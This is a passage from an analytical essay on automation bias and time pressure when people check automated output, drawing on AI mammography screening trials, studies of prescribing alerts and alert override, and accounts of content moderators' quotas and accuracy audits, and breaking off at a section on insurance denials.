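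The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, for AI-supported screening, one radiologist read mammograms with an AI score from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists first looked at a mammogram without the AI's marks and then with them, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations*.

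Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced the reading workload by 44%. If every mammogram has at least one reading, the saving is:

readings saved = (1 − share read twice) ÷ 2

A 44% saving therefore means that only about 12% of the mammograms were read by two radiologists, leaving aside any later discussions. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts.

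| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly passed | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years. They are the trial's best measure of missed cancers, but not all of them result from reading mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, they found visible signs of cancer in only 37 (31%).

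The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that the new method would pass if they could rule out a 20% increase, and it did. The trial is therefore good evidence that interval cancers did not become much more common when most women's mammograms had one reader instead of two, but it does not establish that they became less common.

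The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within the two years without AI. Some may be dangerous cancers caught early, and some might never have harmed the woman. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, considers a real benefit more likely because most were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would give better evidence on this.

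MASAI compared one or two readers with AI against two readers without it, which does not measure automation bias. Radiologists may have missed some cancers because of a low AI score while finding a larger number of others with the AI's help. The trial also does not separate the benefit of the marks from the harm of losing a second reader.

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further and removed people from most readings. Elías-Cabot and colleagues let AI label low-risk examinations as normal, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that they applied both this method and ordinary double reading to the same 31,301 women.

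The trial's abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces, reports a 63.6% lower workload. Screening found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but recalls rose by 14.8%, which failed the trial's test for an acceptable increase. Since the number of cancers detected rose by almost the same proportion (15.2%), a recalled woman was about as likely to have cancer under either method.

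Automation bias could not affect the examinations that no person read. Any cancer the AI missed in them would go undetected in that round of screening. The safety of this method depends on the AI's accuracy, and making radiologists more careful would not help the women screened this way.

### Fewer readings or faster ones

Reducing the number of readings can save as many hours as speeding them up, without shortening the time spent on each one. Suppose two radiologists each spend a minute on every one of 1,000 mammograms, which takes them about 33 hours in total. Cutting 44% of the readings leaves 1,120, or just under 19 hours' work. To save the same time by working faster, they would have to do all 2,000 readings in about 34 seconds each.

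When radiologists read faster, they give less attention to every woman's mammogram, including those of the women most likely to have cancer. Under MASAI's rule, two radiologists still read the mammograms of women with the highest risk scores, while the rest get a single reader who has as much time as before.

The rule also changes how often radiologists see cancer. In Norwegian screening data, the version of the AI that MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If the same was true in Sweden, radiologists would have found cancer in about one in 22 of the mammograms that had two readers, but only about one in 1,000 of those that had one. The prevalence effect should therefore be strongest for the mammograms the AI rated as lower risk, where an omission error is most likely and no second reader will correct it. The AI also gave 55% of Norwegian interval cancers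 a score below 10, so some of the hardest-to-find cancers would be read by only one radiologist.

In Córdoba the radiologists read only the riskier examinations. If the 63.6% reduction in workload came entirely from examinations that no one read, the ones they did read contained about 20 detected cancers per 1,000, roughly three times the usual rate. The higher rate should make it easier for them to stay alert.

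A programme can also use AI without letting it influence the first readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This protects the first readings from automation bias but doesn't reduce the number that radiologists have to do.

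Removing readings may not give radiologists more time, because their employer decides how to use the hours saved. When the machine saved time on Pap smears, regulators raised the daily limit. British screening may face a similar choice. University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) reports that AI could reduce the workload of breast screening by more than 30%. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not fix the immediate need for more radiologists.

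A short-staffed programme might use the saved hours to screen more women at the same reading pace, which is close to what MASAI tested. It might also expect each radiologist to read faster because the AI has already analysed the mammograms. MASAI's results don't support that, because the trial removed second readings but didn't require radiologists to do the remaining readings faster.

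## Prescribing alerts: trusting them, missing what they miss, and dismissing them

Prescribing software acts after the doctor, the reverse of the sequence in AI-assisted radiology. A doctor orders a drug, and the software compares the order with a database of rules and with the patient's record, including age, allergies and other medicines. If it finds a conflict, it shows an alert, and the doctor decides whether to change the order. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) found in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* that 57% of alerts at a large hospital in Seoul concerned the dose, 17% the patient's age and 11% pregnancy.

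A doctor may withhold a medicine the patient needs because the software wrongly warns against it (a commission error). She may also prescribe a dangerous drug because the software fails to warn her (an omission error), or see so many alerts that she dismisses the few that matter. Dismissing a correct alert is not automation bias, since she has relied on the software too little. Lack of time could plausibly contribute to all three mistakes.

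On balance, the software helps. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of research on patient safety, found moderately strong evidence that the software reduces medication errors and weaker evidence that it prevents harm to patients.

### False and missing alerts in a simulated hospital

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested what happens when the alerts are wrong. In the study, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree worked through nine scenarios, each with a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe. In every scenario, one medicine was dangerous for that patient and the others were safe. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

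In three scenarios the software was switched off. In another three it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead. Students could look up any medicine in a standard drug reference built into the system. The researchers told them the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference.

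| Alerts | Dangerous medicine prescribed | Safe medicine withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None (software off) | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students prescribed the dangerous medicine about half the time without correct alerts and about one time in 12 with them. But when the software failed to flag the danger, students did much worse than they had with no software. They also followed nearly two-thirds of the false alerts.

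Judged only on dangerous prescriptions, the software could miss up to about 59% of them and still be worth having, if students kept behaving as they did here. But its false alerts also led students to withhold safe medicines. Over the six scenarios with the software on, half of which had wrong alerts, students prescribed the dangerous medicine about 43% of the time, slightly less than without the software, but withheld the safe one about 35% of the time, nearly five times as often as without it.

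The 77.8% probably overstates the effect of a missing alert on its own. Every scenario with a missing alert also had a false one, and every scenario contained exactly one dangerous medicine. A student who had removed the falsely flagged medicine might reasonably have thought she had dealt with the problem, and so stopped looking.

### More medicines and interruptions

The experiment also varied the workload. Simple scenarios listed three medicines and complex ones listed eight, with more symptoms, test results and allergies to check them against. In a third version, the software interrupted students during a simple scenario and made them calculate a dose before continuing.

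| Scenario, with wrong alerts | Dangerous medicine prescribed | Safe medicine withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 75.0% | 64.2% |

Neither change made automation bias worse. The differences were small, mostly towards less bias, and none was statistically significant. This counts against the simple claim that people rely on a machine more whenever they have more to do. The review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt had listed workload, task complexity and limited time among the factors that influence automation bias.

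Lyell and colleagues had doubts about their null result. Without software, students missed nearly half of the dangers in both simple and complex scenarios, so the complex ones may not have been much harder. Half-finished orders stayed on the screen during interruptions, which made them easy to resume. The researchers also chose their sample size to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that complexity could have raised omission errors by six or seven points without the experiment revealing it, but probably not by 20.

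The larger limitation, for the question of time pressure, is that students could take as long as they liked. They spent a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds on simple scenarios and 5 minutes 25 seconds on complex ones. Someone with a review quota can't double the time she spends on an item when the item is twice as long.

### The effort of checking

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used the system's logs of every visit to the drug reference to see how students checked, leaving out the interrupted scenarios. When students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it if the software was off, 27% if its alerts were wrong and 18% if they were correct. Students who made errors when the alerts were wrong had read less than those who didn't.

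Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when the software had failed to flag it than when the software was off. They seem to have treated the missing alert as a check already done. Even among students who opened the right page, 35% prescribed the dangerous medicine with the software off, and 46% did so when the software had missed it. About 46% of those who looked up a falsely flagged medicine withheld it, although the page contradicted the alert. Manzey and colleagues had seen the same thing in the space-capsule simulation, where some students opened every reading but took in very little.

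Students checked each medicine less in complex scenarios. They spent 34% of their time reading in simple scenarios and 20% in complex ones, which, given the median times, is roughly 18 seconds per medicine and eight seconds per medicine. Yet errors did not increase. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera found this puzzling and suggested that even the simple scenarios were demanding enough to produce the full bias. Alternatively, students with eight medicines may have skipped the ones that looked harmless. This fits the finding that they were about as likely to open the page on the dangerous medicine in complex scenarios as in simple ones. If so, students coped with the extra work by choosing what to check, and a person under a strict time limit might do the same until there was too little time to check even the suspicious items.

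A separate 2018 analysis of the same experiment looked at cognitive load, the mental effort a task takes. Students who made omission errors had experienced lower load than students who made none, but there was no such difference for commission errors. The students who missed dangers had probably left part of the work to the software, rather than struggled to keep up. However, noticing a danger and deciding what to do about it also takes effort, which could also explain why students who missed none had a higher load.

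A similar pattern has appeared with conversational AI. The 2026 paper *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without an AI system. They felt more confident and less burdened with the AI, even in cases where they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. So a checker who says her work has become easier may be getting good help or checking less, and we can't tell which from her report alone.

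The difficulty of checking the machine may matter more than the number of tasks a person is doing. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 papers, six of them from health care. When automation bias appeared in single tasks, people typically had to diagnose a problem, and the machine's answer was complex to verify. This helps to reconcile the findings of the prescribing experiment with those from the flight simulators. A participant watching one gauge can see at a glance whether the automation has failed, but a student with one prescription still has to open a reference, find the relevant warning and connect it to the patient's history. Few of the papers both compared the bias with a control condition and reported whether the difference was significant, so the pattern is only suggestive.

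### Dismissing nearly everything

Unlike these students, doctors at work often override alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. At a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, doctors overrode most alerts even for "very severe" drug interactions (88% of 38,409), according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

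The usual explanation for dismissed alerts is alert fatigue, which means that people get too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones. Ray and Wilson (2026), who reviewed earlier systematic reviews, found that researchers have no clear criteria for identifying it. The override rate can't serve as a criterion, because a doctor may have a good reason to override an alert. If the alert warns of an interaction between two drugs, she may know that the patient has taken both for years without trouble, or she may have already planned blood tests to watch for harm.

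In the same 23 studies, the share of overrides that expert reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at American primary care practices that had already removed many unimportant interaction alerts. Doctors there accepted 40% of the remaining alerts. The researchers sampled 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate.

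Inappropriate overrides can do serious harm because there are so many alerts. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that American clinicians overrode 57.6 million alerts about harmful drug effects in 2014. About 5.5 million of those overrides were inappropriate, and they led to roughly 196,600 injuries or other adverse events. On these figures, about nine in ten overrides were justified, which makes it harder for doctors to notice the alerts they should act on.

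### The number of alerts and the number of patients

If overwork causes alert fatigue, clinicians who see more patients should accept fewer alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records contained about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

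The reminders are more informative than the drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the alerts, which left little room for that rate to vary. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference to this rate, but for each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were ones they had already seen for the same patient that year.

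A 30% fall is steep enough that adding reminders could reduce the total number clinicians accept. Suppose clinicians who get three reminders per visit accept 20% of them, or 60 per 100 visits. At the same rate of decline, those who get four would accept 14%, or 56 per 100 visits, and those who get five would accept about 10%, or 49. The typical clinician in the study got 3.2 per visit. The 30% figure comes from comparing different clinicians, though, and those who got more reminders may have differed in other ways, even after the researchers adjusted for how many illnesses their patients had.

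The null result for patients and visits is weaker evidence about time pressure than it seems. The median was 1,357 visits a year, only about six a day for someone working full time. Many of these clinicians probably worked part time, so the annual total partly measures how many days they worked. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day, two days a week, has fewer visits than one who sees 15 a day, five days a week, but is more rushed. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure, interruptions or multitasking.

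Other studies disagree about whether the number of alerts matters. Ancker and colleagues cite two analyses that found no relationship between the volume of alerts and the share that doctors override. They also cite one in which the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of unimportant alerts shown at the same time. Inappropriate overrides are the more relevant measure, since a high overall override rate can mean that the alerts are poor.

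The best evidence that excess alerts do harm comes from a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, summarised in AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. When the software warned only about high-risk drug interactions, staff gave patients 12% fewer high-risk combinations. Which alerts are removed probably matters too. In a survey reported in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, physicians ranked two administrative alerts as the most problematic, one about a pharmacy deadline and one about lower payments for prescriptions with many drugs. Their hospital then removed two types of alert that it judged not critical to patient safety. One only told doctors that a drug was powerful. Doctors may have learned to ignore such messages with almost no effort, in which case removing them would free little attention for anything else.

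### Alerts dismissed in under three seconds

Wang and colleagues timed how fast doctors in a Singapore hospital dismissed an alert about urinary catheters rather than drugs. Catheters can cause infections if they stay in too long, so whenever a doctor opened the record of a patient who had had one for an extended period, the alert appeared as a reminder to consider removing it. The doctor could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or click to dismiss the alert, which then reappeared the next time anyone opened the record.

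Over 20 months, 1,152 doctors dismissed 91% of 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 73% of all alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at a doctor's first alert to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth. Senior specialists responded about as quickly as interns.

The researchers attribute much of this to habit, which they measured with a running score:

new score = old score + learning rate × (latest action − old score)

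The latest action counts as one if the doctor dismissed the alert and zero otherwise. With a learning rate of 0.05, ten dismissals in a row raise the score from zero to 0.40. Doctors with higher scores were more likely to dismiss the next alert and did so faster.

The score is a weighted average of the doctor's earlier responses, so it would also predict dismissals by a doctor with a lasting good reason for them. A doctor who opens the same record eight times, for a patient who still needs the catheter, will dismiss the alert eight times without any lapse of attention. The speed of the dismissals is harder to explain this way because a second is too short to read the alert, though a doctor who recognises it doesn't need to read it again. Ancker and colleagues found no consistent decline in how often clinicians accepted six newly introduced reminders, so growing familiarity does not always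 lead to more dismissals.

### Whether load favours the quickest response

The students obeyed most false alerts, while the Singapore doctors dismissed nearly all alerts, true or not. Both groups may have chosen whatever took the least work. Students could resolve an alert by removing the medicine, but they had to enter a reason if they kept it. In Singapore, dismissing an alert took one click, and the alternatives took longer.

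If people save effort in this way, a heavier workload should make them more likely to choose the quickest response, and the kind of error they make should depend on the screen's design.

| On the screen | Quickest response | Error that load should increase |
|---|---|---|
| Alert with a one-click dismissal | Dismiss it | Ignoring a correct warning |
| Alert that needs a reason to override | Drop the medicine | Commission error |
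| No alert | Sign the order | Omission error |
| Order already filled in by software | Sign it | Commission error |

The last row would also apply to replies to patients that an AI has drafted.

There is decent evidence that effort affects how people respond to automated systems. In the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction took more work. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

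But effort can't be the main reason for most overrides. One hospital made doctors contact a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, before they could override an alert about a drug combination that the package inserts advise against. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* reports that they still overrode 65% of these alerts, which they can't have done to save time. In Seoul the alerts appeared as a line of text under the order, and doctors could ignore them without clicking anything. Cha and colleagues report an override rate of 62%, but it would have been close to 100% if doctors had always taken the easiest course. The rate did rise after about a year, and it rose more among doctors who received more alerts.

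The students also differed from the doctors in ways unrelated to clicks. They had less knowledge to judge an alert by, and the researchers had told them that alerts were highly accurate, whereas working doctors have seen thousands of irrelevant ones. The students were also entering a list that someone else had written, while a doctor who gets an alert about her own order has already decided that the patient should have the drug. In Ancker and colleagues' data, nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert. Both groups used the same software and clicking took them the same effort, so training or confidence probably explains the gap.

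The claim about load has less support than the claim about effort. In the Australian experiment, students could respond quickly to a false alert by removing the flagged medicine, but they did so no more often in complex scenarios or after an interruption. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that doctors in a Korean emergency department overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Doctors there are presumably under the most pressure when treating the sickest patients, but they also have the strongest reason to take warnings seriously, so the two influences may have offset each other.

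A direct test would show two groups of doctors the same alerts, let one group dismiss an alert with one click and the other remove the drug with one click, and give half of each group much less time. If load makes doctors choose the quickest response, those with less time should dismiss more alerts in the first group and remove more drugs in the second. If they dismiss more alerts in both groups, they are probably falling back on their own first decision, and making alerts harder to dismiss would slow them down without changing many prescriptions.

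## Content moderation: daily targets and accuracy scores

Content moderators, who decide whether posts on a social network break its rules, often have a set number of seconds for each decision, a limit doctors seldom have when dealing with an alert.

Much of the screening is automated before a moderator sees anything. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). Software also assigns posts to moderators. In *Hard Questions* (2018), Ellen Silver, then a Facebook vice-president, explained that the company's system sent user-reported posts to teams chosen by language or type of violation. Each reviewer worked through a queue of these posts.

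A moderator who relies on automated labels could remove a harmless joke that was wrongly labeled or leave up a threat that wasn't labeled. But most published accounts of the job describe people judging posts that users had reported, and it is unclear how often they also saw an automated label. These accounts are therefore better evidence of time pressure than of automation bias.

### Seconds per post

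Most of the documented targets come from contractors, outside companies that employ many moderators. Casey Newton interviewed a dozen current and former Cognizant employees in Phoenix for *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (2019). Reuters' *Indian Facebook content monitoring workers complain of low-pay, stress on job* (2019) draws on accounts from seven reviewers at Genpact in Hyderabad. Perrigo's *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (2022) uses interviews and internal documents from Sama in Nairobi. The TikTok figures are allegations from a lawsuit by a moderator at Telus International (Joseph Saveri Law Firm, *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2021).

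| Contractor and client | Date of account | Reported target or pace |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizant, for Facebook | February 2019 | Up to 400 posts a day, under 30 seconds each, 95% accuracy |
| Genpact, for Facebook | March 2019 | 2,000 posts in eight hours on a busy day, 98% accuracy |
| Telus, for TikTok (alleged) | December 2021 | At most 25 seconds per video, 80% accuracy |
| Sama, for Facebook | February 2022 | Average of 50 seconds per post |

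A Genpact moderator reviewing 2,000 posts in eight hours would have an average of 14.4 seconds for each, or 12.6 with an hour of breaks. The posts were nudity and pornography, which Silver said reviewers could often judge within seconds, so the pace may have been manageable for most posts.

The TikTok complaint also alleges that moderators watched three to ten videos at the same time. If the 25 seconds covered a whole batch, each video got 2.5 to 8.3 seconds of attention. A second lawsuit, reported by Michigan Public (2022), also alleges a 25-second limit and that moderators watched several videos at once to meet quotas. It further alleges that TikTok tied their pay to how well they moderated.

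Facebook disputed that it set quotas. Silver wrote that reviewers "aren't required to evaluate any set number of posts" and that the company encouraged them to take the time they needed. In 2019 she told Reuters that Facebook tracked handling time to plan staffing and check whether its policies were clear, but she acknowledged that some older procedures may have made moderators feel pressured. One Phoenix moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel, had no formal quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s.

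A target for average handling time amounts to a review quota. At Sama's target of 50 seconds per post, someone who reviews for seven hours must finish 504 posts. Employees told Perrigo that the target could fall to 36 seconds or rise to 70, depending on workload and staffing, which would mean 700 or 360 posts. Team leaders could reprimand people who were too slow, and might move them to a training programme if they did not speed up.

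Sama's changing target could have served as a natural experiment. If moderators made more mistakes in weeks with a 36-second target, that would suggest that time pressure made them less accurate, although busy weeks might also bring harder posts. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

Employers can also increase moderators' workload by requiring more viewing time each day. The Intercept (2020) reported that many of Facebook's outsourced moderators had to view disturbing content for an extra 48 minutes a day.

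People at different contractors described similar targets, which is fairly good evidence that moderators worked under time pressure, but interviews like these can't show how many mistakes it caused. Six people told Newton they had made errors because they saw outdated guidance at the top of an internal news feed, which could happen to a moderator with plenty of time. People who talk to reporters may also be unhappier than their colleagues. Five volunteers described the job more favourably when Newton visited the site, but their boss was sitting beside them.

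### When accuracy means agreement

Facebook told its contractors to put accuracy above everything else. In the flight simulations, students who were accountable for accuracy made fewer errors, so this instruction might have offset some of the pressure to hurry. The way Facebook measured accuracy makes that less certain.

Each week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions. A second Cognizant employee reviewed them, and Facebook staff then audited some of that employee's verdicts. A decision counted as accurate if the auditors agreed with it. Miguel pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as correct. Moderators could appeal when a decision was marked as an error, and some confronted auditors in the car park to get their points back.

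Such a small sample also makes the score unreliable. Suppose the auditors are always right and each week's sample of 55 decisions is scored separately. A moderator who is right 95% of the time would fall below the 95% target in about half of all weeks, and one who is right 98% of the time would miss it about one week in ten. Newton reports that moderators who scored below 95 risked losing their jobs, so even an accurate moderator had reason to worry about every disagreement with an auditor.

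A machine's label could make agreement an even worse measure. For example, two moderators might review the same 1,000 posts, 960 of which the machine has labeled correctly. One moderator accepts every label. The other checks carefully, finds half of the 40 wrong labels, and mistakenly changes ten right ones. The table gives their expected scores with three different auditors, assuming that an auditor is equally likely to find a wrong label whether or not the moderator found it.

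| Auditor | Moderator who accepts everything | Moderator who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Always knows the right answer | 96% | 97% |
| Finds a quarter of the wrong labels | 99% | 97% |
| Accepts every label | 100% | 97% |

The careful moderator makes fewer mistakes, but she scores lower unless the auditor is good at finding the machine's errors. She would miss a 98% target, like the one reported at Genpact, with all three auditors, while the moderator who never checks would miss it only with the first. It is unclear whether auditors at these companies saw machine labels, but if they did, a moderator worried about her score was safest agreeing with the machine.

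If the software can meet an accuracy target alone, the target gives moderators no reason to check its labels, even with a perfect auditor. A moderator who accepted every label from software that is right 85% of the time would pass the 80% target alleged at TikTok. If the software were wrong on 4% of posts, an audit of 55 decisions would contain only about two of its errors, far too few to estimate the share a moderator catches. Planting known errors in the review queue would give a better estimate.

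Using two moderators helps only when they disagree. The TikTok complaint alleges that each reported video went to two people. If both follow the same wrong label, they will agree on the wrong decision. *Venire* (Koshy, 2024) describes software that learns from moderators' past decisions which cases they are likely to disagree about, and sends those cases to a panel. In a study with real cases, the software helped moderators decide difficult cases more confidently. But it would probably not send the panel cases in which every moderator makes the same mistake, because the moderators would agree on them.

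### Experiments with machine labels

The evidence that machine labels influence people is stronger than the evidence that quotas increase that influence. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, were drawn towards a language model's suggested labels in a deliberately ambiguous task. The paper cautions that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence and that specialists might reject bad suggestions more readily. Many moderation decisions are similarly ambiguous. If a platform treats the label most reviewers choose as correct, and the machine's suggestions have influenced those reviewers, the machine will appear more accurate than it is.

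*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, concludes that hints from a model had a negligible influence on annotators, but this doesn't follow from its results. The same annotators labelled some posts with hints and another 500 without. Their agreement with one another was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without, on a scale where zero means no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. Hints can change which answers people agree on without changing how often they agree. To measure the hints' influence, the researchers would have to compare labels for the same posts with and without hints, ideally including some wrong hints.

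The annotation experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which Bengio and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing a moderator's incentives, because some participants had to do more work to reject the AI's output than to accept it. These participants missed more of the AI's mistakes, but they also wrongly changed fewer correct annotations.

Facebook's review process had a similar asymmetry. To remove a post, Miguel had to choose the rule it broke, and choosing the wrong rule counted as an error even if the post deserved removal. Leaving a post up required no such choice, so with a doubtful post it took less work and gave him one fewer way to lose points. If moderators respond as the participants did, this design should increase omission errors when the software has flagged nothing, but it might protect harmless posts from a false label.

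In the same experiment, some participants could earn a payment based on performance, but it did not improve their accuracy. This differs from paying for each finished item, which would reward speed. The result suggests that a bonus for accuracy might not be enough to offset the effect of a quota.

Time limits probably matter most for difficult posts. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), 1,854 American adults each saw 15 pairs of posts and chose which was more likely to break a policy like that of X (formerly Twitter). They took longer over harder comparisons, so a fixed limit would cut the most time from those. But the participants had no time limit and saw no machine labels, so the study can't show whether hurrying would make them follow such labels.

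No published experiment appears to have given working moderators wrong machine labels while varying their quota, time per post or pay per item. There is therefore little direct evidence that quotas increase automation bias in moderation. The indirect evidence comes from studies of other tasks, such as the pathology experiment with a countdown, and from incentives that seem to favour agreeing with the machine label.

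A platform could also have moderators write rules in advance for when to trust the model, instead of approving labels one at a time. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) studies such a system. A moderator might trust the model on comments containing certain insults, for example, but not on sarcasm. She can think about each rule without time pressure. A bad rule would produce many errors, though, so someone would still have to check a sample of the results.

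### Appeals and reversals

Appeals offer some evidence from real platforms because they show when a company reverses a decision. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse, and indicators of how accurate their automated systems are. Meta (2024) is one such report, covering Facebook from April to September 2024.

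The share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure the platform's error rate, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 5% of the removals are wrong. If one in ten people with a wrongly removed post appeals, and one in a hundred of the others, the platform will get 5,000 justified appeals and 9,500 unjustified ones. If it decides them all correctly, it will reverse 34% of the appealed removals, although only 5% of all removals were wrong.

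Appeals also reveal more about harmless posts that a platform removed than about harmful ones it left up. People usually notice when their own post disappears, but nobody may complain about a scam that the software missed. Reversal figures therefore probably leave out most omission errors. They also do not show why the first decision was wrong, since a rushed moderator, an unclear rule and a bad machine label can all lead to the same reversal.

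A fall in reversals on appeal is particularly hard to interpret because it could mean that first decisions have improved, that users have found it harder to appeal, or that appeal reviewers have become more inclined to confirm the machine's decision.

Estimates of total mistakes have similar problems. A 2020 report from New York University, described in ITPro's *Study calls for Facebook to stop outsourcing content moderation*, multiplied three million flagged items a day by Facebook's own error rate of 10% and got 300,000 mistakes a day. That rate is close to the disagreement rate in Phoenix, where the percentage of moderators' decisions that auditors agreed with was usually in the high 80s or low 90s. The estimate doesn't show how many of these errors moderators copied from a machine and how many they made on their own.

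### Moderators' work in 2026

AI has now taken over much of this work. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that it would use more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the companies that had supplied moderators. By mid-2026, language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and the company planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report.

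TikTok has also cut staff. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes layoffs at TikTok and Meta affecting hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain, with some of the work moving elsewhere. Moderators still have a lot of work. If automation accounted for more than 97% of TikTok's 188 million removals in three months, people could still have removed as many as 5.6 million videos, in addition to those they watched and left up.

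Meta reports that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If human moderators were wrong on 10% of posts, 13% fewer mistakes would mean an error rate of 8.7%, which is an improvement but still leaves many errors to find. The comparison also depends on who decided the right answers. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If those reviewers were rushed, the models may have learned some of their mistakes, and a test based on similar decisions would not reveal them.

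Some employees dispute that the change has gone well. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that staff told the *Guardian* that the AI often removes posts it shouldn't, especially in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes fixed. Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff. Meta rejects the claim that its moderation is dysfunctional and notes that users can appeal.

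Meta says people will continue to evaluate the AI and make the most serious decisions, including appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. These cases should take longer than the old queue did. Suppose 80% of posts need ten seconds and the rest need two minutes, so the average is 32 seconds. If AI takes all the ten-second posts, the average for moderators rises to two minutes. A company that kept a 32-second target would then give them about a quarter of the time they need.

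Appeals may suit human reviewers better in one respect. In the example above, 34% of appeals were justified although only 5% of removals were wrong, so a reviewer would encounter the AI's mistakes often enough to stay alert. But she would also know from the appeal what the first decision was. She could judge the post before seeing that decision, which would prevent her from just confirming it, but on a team with half its former staff she might still have very little time to review each post.

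## Insurance denials, risk scores and military targets approved in seconds

Doctors at insurance companies, clerks in job centres and officers choosing targets for air strikes all sign off on decisions that a machine has prepared. In some well-known cases they reportedly did so within seconds, or almost never disagreed. To judge such a check, we would want to know how long it took, how often the person changed the result, and how often the result was wrong. All three figures are available for hardly any of these cases.

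### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

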